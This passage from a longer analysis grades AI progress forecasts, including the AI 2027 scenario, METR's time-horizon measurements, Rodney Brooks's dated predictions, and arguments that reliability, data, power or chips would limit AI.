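Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared each measure with its predicted path, and in February put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in a July note. The AI Futures Project’s latest grading, from August 2026, put it at 70% to 90%. Todd gives the same range, but he is quoting the scenario’s authors, so his figure is not an independent estimate.

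A pace of 75% means that something the scenario expected to take three months takes four. Fully automated coding was due in early 2027, about 21 months after publication, and superintelligence about 11 months later. Dividing those periods by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
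| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

These dates assume that the pace stays the same. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and research staff to slow, which moved the date for automated coding to mid-2028 at the 65% pace. In the scenario, AI also greatly speeds up AI research in 2027, and progress in 2025 is weak evidence about whether that will happen.

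### What the pace hides

The overall figure depends on how the authors average. In February, they got 58% to 66% by averaging first within categories such as benchmarks and revenue, and then across them. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. By August they had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those was a clear miss, with a predicted score of 85% on the software test SWE-bench Verified when the best system reached 74.5%. Some of the rise since February may therefore come from the change in which predictions they counted.

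The same measure can get different grades depending on which version of the forecast it is compared with. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. By February that length was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. Another measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was graded at 17%. According to an explanation on Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the measure's starting value.

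AI company revenue has been well above what the scenario projected. The scenario put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

Some predictions were wrong about what would happen rather than when. In the scenario, China had merged its main AI projects by mid-2026 and given them priority for computing power. The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this in August. It said its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, although it also wondered whether the survey it had chosen was a poor measure of that attention.

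Other qualitative predictions were roughly right. The scenario predicted that the agents of 2025 would often bungle tasks and struggle to attract ordinary users, while specialised coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) describes AI browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity that struggled to gain users. But by September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year.

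The most serious criticism, in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is based on data OpenAI and Google published on how well AI did their own staff's tasks. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times greater.

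The two scales differ because METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would take, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would still leave a gap of more than tenfold. A hundredfold gap is about seven doublings, so rapid growth could close it within a few years. But Naam found that between June and October the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted. A pace of 75% could therefore mean that everything is slightly late, or that revenue is early and AI that can work alone is very late.

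### The forecasts that replaced it

Kokotajlo now forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026. It moved slightly earlier again in August.

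The method Kokotajlo and his colleagues now prefer starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. His central estimate in August was that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over their speed without it. He expected this gain to double every five months, and an Automated Coder to correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

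The starting figure for the speed-up from AI is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that AI made them four times as fast, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A starting figure of 1.04 would put the date at about April 2030.

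Kokotajlo finds it encouraging that two other methods, based on revenue and on task length, give similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views. The forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a missed date will not show that the forecast was wrong.

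### Radiologists and programmers

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. By 2025 American hospitals employed more radiologists than in 2016 and were struggling to find enough. That year Hinton said he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

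That defence is reasonable for the capability, since software has become much better at reading scans, but it does not work for the advice. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, combine the images with the patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors. Faster reading can also increase demand for scans. A doctor who began five years of training in 2016 would have found plenty of work after qualifying in 2021, when Hinton expected AI to take over.

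Company leaders have made similar claims about programming. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, said AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, as Observer reports. Amodei was therefore about right for his own company, but his forecast covered code everywhere. A company that makes a coding tool is likely to be among the first to rely on it, and most employers adopt new tools more slowly.

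Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, which means by January 2027 at the latest. The tasks in Naam's data are short, which suggests that people at OpenAI and Google still have to divide up and check much of the work, so the forecast is probably too early.

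Todd scored various forecasts from the past 18 months and found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Predictions of slow progress often did worse. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy". About a year later, AI was solving hundreds of important open problems.

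### Brooks's dated doubts

Brooks, who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is unusual among sceptics because he gives dates. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. For most items he gave a year before which the event would not happen, and for some he also gave a year by which it would.

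In the summer of 2026, Brooks used *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* to grade all his predictions due before 2030, including some that were not yet due. He had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Some readers at the time thought this far too pessimistic, but the share was below 8.5% in 2025. He had also predicted that, before 2028, robots would not be giving old people several kinds of physical help or carrying parcels from a van into a house. He has seen no convincing demonstration of either.

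These are good results, especially compared with what car companies were promising at the time. But a prediction that something will not happen before 2028 is right whether it happens in 2029 or never, so this kind of forecast cannot be too optimistic. Brooks's predictions that something would happen by a certain date can be, and some were. He expected more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026, but neither of the two companies in that business is now flying passengers.

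Brooks's predictions are hardest to score when they depend on definitions. He predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose their pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Most people would probably say that Waymo already does. Brooks objects that Waymo's cars rely on remote staff, so the industry has not delivered what it promised in 2018, and he wants credit for predictions like this one. He agreed to count Waymo for a different prediction, that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028. By his count, Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so including it doesn't threaten that prediction.

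His list also covers little of the technology that has moved fastest, because most of the items concern machines that have to work in streets, homes or space. One exception was a conversational system that could keep track of a long exchange without falling into obvious patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and working products in 2025, which was slightly late but much closer than many forecasts about AI. Being right about robots is therefore weak evidence that he or anyone else would be right to doubt AI that works only on a computer.

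### Who gains from a forecast

Amodei has a reason to exaggerate, because his company sells coding tools and a forecast that AI will soon do most programming helps it attract customers, investors and staff. He also has better information than the public, because he sees systems earlier. Todd's rule of thumb is useful because it corrects for the exaggeration while still using that information.

The AI Futures Project owes much of its influence to a scenario in which superintelligence comes soon. It grades its own predictions, and has published its misses, its spreadsheet and an error in its graph. This openness makes its grades easier to trust, but the group still chooses which predictions to count. When the futurist Andy Hines graded his own forecasts, he was noticeably more generous than his colleagues.

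Sceptics can have a commercial interest in their forecasts too. Brooks runs a company that makes warehouse robots, and in his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* he contrasts them with Waymo's cars and dismisses demonstrations of humanoid robots as theatre. He may well be right about both, and he includes a section on what he nearly got wrong. But an independent grader would have decided whether Waymo's cars count as driverless before looking at which answer favoured Brooks.

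## Judging AI by its errors and by its need for power, chips and data

Brooks doubts robots because they have to cope with streets and homes. People who doubt language models, which work entirely on computers, usually repeat the earlier objections about reliability and infrastructure. They argue that the models make too many mistakes, or that developers will run out of text, electricity or chips. Critics of AI have often stated their premises, which makes their arguments easier to check than most older dismissals.

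### False statements

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text, so it can produce a fluent false statement as easily as a true one. Critics add that a model usually sounds just as confident when it is wrong. If users have to check every statement, the model may not save them any work.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which models were asked how sure they were of their answers. Their stated confidence clustered between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. In 2024, the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved that a well-calibrated language model must invent some answers about rare facts, because a fact that appears only once in the training text fits no pattern that would distinguish it from a plausible falsehood.

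That proof applies to a model that relies only on its training. A system that can look things up, or answer "I don't know", can avoid many of these errors. Kalai and others argued in 2025 that developers had discouraged models from giving that answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, guessing raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance was above 50%. Some of the error rate therefore comes from a scoring rule that developers can change. The confidence studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often the models of late 2026 are wrong.

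### Errors that compound

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that long answers from language models were bound to go wrong. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of n tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

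This is the formula for a chain of steps in which any single error is fatal, and it depends on the same assumptions. But many tokens don't affect the result, and models can recover from some mistakes. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and a model that runs its own code can detect when the code fails and rewrite it.

The argument also fails as a forecast if e falls fast enough, and e seems to have done so. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates of how long a programming task various models could complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimates were 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. If failures build up at a constant rate per minute of human work,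 as LeCun's formula implies, that rate fell by a factor of about 1,400. The engineers who doubted ENIAC made a similar mistake by putting the wrong failure rate into a correct calculation.

### What a system can do and what it does dependably

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, accept that models are very capable. In a 2024 essay, *AI Companies Are Pivoting from Creating Gods to Building Products. Good*, they argued that researchers call a model capable of a task if it sometimes succeeds, but customers need it to succeed nearly every time. Their example was an AI travel agent that books the right destination only 90% of the time.

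Kapoor and Narayanan later helped measure the difference between capability and reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models gave consistent results on repeated runs of a task, coped with small changes to it, failed predictably and avoided serious harm. It found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

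Marcus makes a broader case, calling reliability the key problem with generative AI. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objected to the excitement over METR's results because they require only 50% success. He pointed out that nobody had data for 95% or 99% success, so nobody knew whether those curves would keep rising. He also attributed much of the recent progress to tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code.

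Whether reliability comes from the model or from its tools makes little difference to a user. Eckert made ENIAC dependable partly by running ordinary valves at low voltage, and the computer was as useful as if the valves themselves had been better. Forecasters do need to know where the gains come from, because gains that depend on tools for checking code will not extend to work that no tool can check.

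### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to an AI system, usually six times each. It fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures how hard a task the system can do, not how long the system takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the system is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

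The people METR times are new to the project, so regular staff might be much faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that AI did substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths varied widely.

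The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one because systems succeed 80% of the time only on easier tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, which supported the view that AI systems were getting better at succeeding occasionally but not at succeeding reliably.

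That changed within six months. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in spring 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to Naam. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts its 50% horizon at roughly 16 hours. Between the two models, the 80% horizon grew about ninefold and the 50% horizon a little more than threefold. The comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks between the two measurements and warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable.

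Forecasters were too cautious about both horizons. Most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that AI reached it in April. Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) forecast in January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours only weeks later.

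### Ord's constant failure rate

Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an AI system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

2^(−t/T)

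Here T is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. For an 80% chance, t = T × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32T. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Margondai and colleagues write that METR's data fit this model, but they put the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is shorter than a constant failure rate implies. The ratio was less than a tenth for Opus 4.5 and about a quarter again for Mythos Preview. The table shows how much the shape of the failure model matters for Opus 4.5. The last column extends the kind of curve METR uses through the two published horizons.

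| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon from a METR-style curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

Neither 99% figure was measured. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could greatly change the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. Marcus is right that there is no data yet to support this.

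Ord's model probably fails because some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had carried the same 50% chance of failure, six attempts would have given identical results on only about one task in 30. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the average success rate fall quickly at first and then slowly, which lowers the 80% horizon to less than a third of the 50% one.

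OpenAI's internal results also show success falling less on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 46% would have fallen to about 21%.

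This clustering helps users who can learn which tasks the system handles well, because the system is far more reliable on those tasks than it is on average. But running the system again won't help with a task it always fails.

### Whether the growth is levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data fit an S-shaped curve at least as well as an exponential one. They fitted their curve to 15 leading models up to November 2025, and its growth starts to slow after 6 June 2025. They presented this result to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as a forecast of its own.

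Ge and colleagues' curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but the method of comparison favoured their curve. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so doubling from one minute to two counts as much as doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so the latest few models largely determined the result. Their curve also had an extra parameter to adjust.

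Later results counted strongly against that curve. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its value at the turning point. The best horizon in June 2025 was about two hours, which implies a ceiling of about four hours. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 above that ceiling in December, though the paper's data did not include it. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 began at 5.3 hours.

The same paper makes a more durable argument by treating AI capability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the newer training in reasoning, each following its own S-shaped curve. When one slows, the next can keep total capability growing almost exponentially. Ge and colleagues estimated that growth from the basic models began to slow in November 2024 and that growth from reasoning would slow from June 2026. On this view, continued exponential growth depends on new breakthroughs,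 which have been common in AI but are not guaranteed by any trend.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found steady growth by another method. They used 1,324 test scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, without assuming how ability changes over time. The best models improved by a nearly constant amount each year, equivalent to a time horizon that doubles every four to five months. They measured this improvement independently of METR's task times, but used METR's results to convert it to a doubling time.

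The time a task takes humans may also be a misleading scale for how hard it is for AI, an objection Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found some support for this when he reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models' 50% horizons passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the scale may explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years. It cannot explain the growth since then from 30 minutes to many hours.

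METR's bigger difficulty in 2026 has been a shortage of hard tasks. When it enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). The 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon starts at the low end and doubles every seven months, it reaches 14 hours by December 2026. If it starts at the high end and doubles every four months, it exceeds 370. Uncertainty about where AI stood in February accounts for more of that gap than disagreement over how fast it is improving.

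On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to its full title, those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of them are still growing exponentially. Growth in METR's measure has therefore not visibly levelled off, but an exponential fitted to benchmark tasks is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

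### Where checking is cheap

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the one before. An AI system that finds a valid proof once in 1,000 independent attempts has about a 99% chance of finding one within 4,600 attempts, and the checker can pick it out without anyone reading the failures. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Automatic checking is one reason AI could solve hundreds of open problems in mathematics while it was still unreliable at ordinary office work.

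AI also improves faster at tasks whose results are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt many tasks and rewards it for success, which is simple when a computer can score the attempts. Training a model to choose a research direction is much harder because the result may take months to appear and experts may disagree about it.

In one of its new tasks, METR asked models to design tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

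Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks in METR's original measure leave out much of what makes real work hard. They seldom involve other people or scarce resources, and a system that makes a mistake can usually try again. In real work, a system that deletes a customer's records may not be able to undo the mistake. METR had listed these limitations itself.

How AI compares with experts also depends on how much time both are given. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, the set of open-ended machine learning problems, in which the best AI systems scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the AI. Those systems are now old, so the point at which experts overtake AI has probably moved.

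### Evidence from use

By October 2026 AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure includes a change whether an engineer rewrote half of it or made one suggestion, so it doesn't measure how often the AI failed. It is better evidence about whether AI can replace programmers. If only about one change in eight needs no human help, a company cannot yet dismiss its programmers, though each of them may produce much more.

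According to OpenAI's figures, its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher starts again whenever the agent fails. At 23% success, the agent saves about 6% of the researcher's time on average. At 46%, it saves 29%. The success rate doubled, but the time saved grew almost fivefold because handing over and checking each task still took half an hour.

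Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

If the odds of success on four-to-eight-hour tasks kept growing as they did from March to October, agents would complete 80% of them by about September 2027 and 95% by mid-2028. But Naam found that the length of tasks OpenAI's models can complete with 80% success has grown slowly, which suggests that progress at moderate success rates may be a poor guide to progress at high ones.

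OpenAI's researchers value AI agents even though the agents are unreliable. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Researchers were also asked, in separate questions, how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of computing power and 40% of staff. OpenAI sells these agents and its researchers do not pay list prices, so other employers may value the agents less.

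Ordinary businesses have changed more slowly. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as before. Unreliability may be part of the reason, as may the time it takes to reorganise work or people's tendency to lose confidence in a machine after seeing it make a mistake. The surveys don't separate these causes, so they are weak evidence for the reliability objection. They count against forecasts that capable AI would quickly raise profits everywhere.

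Agents have also failed in ways that an average success rate hides. Margondai and colleagues describe Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation in which models ran a small vending business over a long period. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and never recovered. An owner would need to notice such a failure early, even if most runs made money.

### Forecasts that data, power or chips would run out

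People worried about how much electricity computing would need long before language models. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that computers and the Internet could be using half the output of America's electric grid within a decade. Masanet and colleagues (2020) found that data centres used only about 1% of the world's electricity in 2018. Between 2010 and 2018 their computing work rose more than sixfold, but their electricity use rose only about 6% because equipment became much more efficient.

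The best-known forecast of a limit on AI is *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2022), in which Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. They wrote that growth might slow unless developers used data more efficiently or found new sources. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well and to train on the same text several times.

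People who inferred from a shortage of text that AI progress would stop were wrong. Some experts thought the supply of text had already reached its limit. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that AI had reached "peak data" and that the usual way of training basic models on ever more text would end. This fits well with Ge and colleagues' estimate that growth from basic models began to slow in November 2024. But time horizons kept growing, because developers could train models to reason on problems with checkable answers, which computers can generate in large numbers. Todd disagrees that the older method stopped working, and lists it among four sources of progress that have all continued.

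Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated in *AI and Compute* that if the computing used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the 2010s, a single run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2026. They concluded that growth in computing would have to slow, and it did, from more than elevenfold a year to the 3.6-fold that Crox estimated. AI kept improving because 3.6-fold is still fast and algorithms improved too.

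Most forecasts about electricity for AI have not reached their target dates yet. In November 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that power shortages would restrict 40% of AI data centres by 2027. A few months earlier, Epoch AI had estimated that supplies of power, chips and data would allow training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, and that power and chips would be the tightest limits. The two forecasts are compatible, because a shortage can delay many data centres while the richest companies still get the power they need.

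Companies have also found ways to get power without the grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought gas turbines to its Memphis data centre instead of waiting for a full grid connection, much as early users of electric light had their own generators. Local residents and campaigners objected to the turbines' pollution.

Efficiency gains like those of the 2010s may not be enough to hold down data centres' electricity use this time. In 2025 the IEA projected that this use would more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the world total. The bigger uncertainty for AI forecasts is how much recent progress came from rapidly growing budgets. Naam reports that METR found Anthropic's internal measure of capability rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and thought AI's help with research was probably the main reason for the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and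 Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, a limit on money, power or chips would slow progress considerably, though perhaps not stop it.

### AI and the signs from history

In three respects, AI resembles the technologies that doubters wrongly dismissed. Its failures on measurable tasks are becoming rarer very quickly, as they did for valves and quantum computers. It also has early uses in which mistakes are tolerable, above all programming, where customers already pay enough to fund further development. And it reached most of those customers over an existing network, as Baran had hoped to do with telephone wires.

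In work where mistakes are rare but serious, AI looks more like driverless cars. Such work may need a success rate of 99.9% or higher, and nobody has measured how far AI is from that. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a situation that makes one fail may make thousands fail at once, as happened to Waymo's cars during the power cut in San Francisco. Forecasts that AI will soon do this work alone deserve as much doubt as the car companies' forecasts for 2020, even though AI is improving faster.

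The difficulty of containing failures, which best separated the historical cases, depends on how AI is used. A false proof takes almost no effort to reject, while a bad choice of research direction can waste a year. Bersey's cab company could deal with every flat battery and still lose money, and an AI agent could likewise save researchers time but cost too much to run. Usage of $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices comes to about $600,000 over 250 working days, so an ordinary employer would need a large gain in output to justify it.

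The sign that compares a technology with its incumbent is hard to apply to AI, because the people whose work AI might take over are using it themselves. The relevant comparison is therefore often between AI alone and a person with AI. Margondai and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments as evidence that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, though most of those experiments used older and simpler systems.

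The historical cases also give little guidance on a technology that helps improve itself. Engineers used computers to design better computers, but people still did nearly all the thinking. If AI takes over much of the research that makes AI more reliable, its failure rate could fall faster than any past trend suggests. Alternatively, it might improve quickly only at work that a computer can check, and METR's results on designing tests are an early sign of that.
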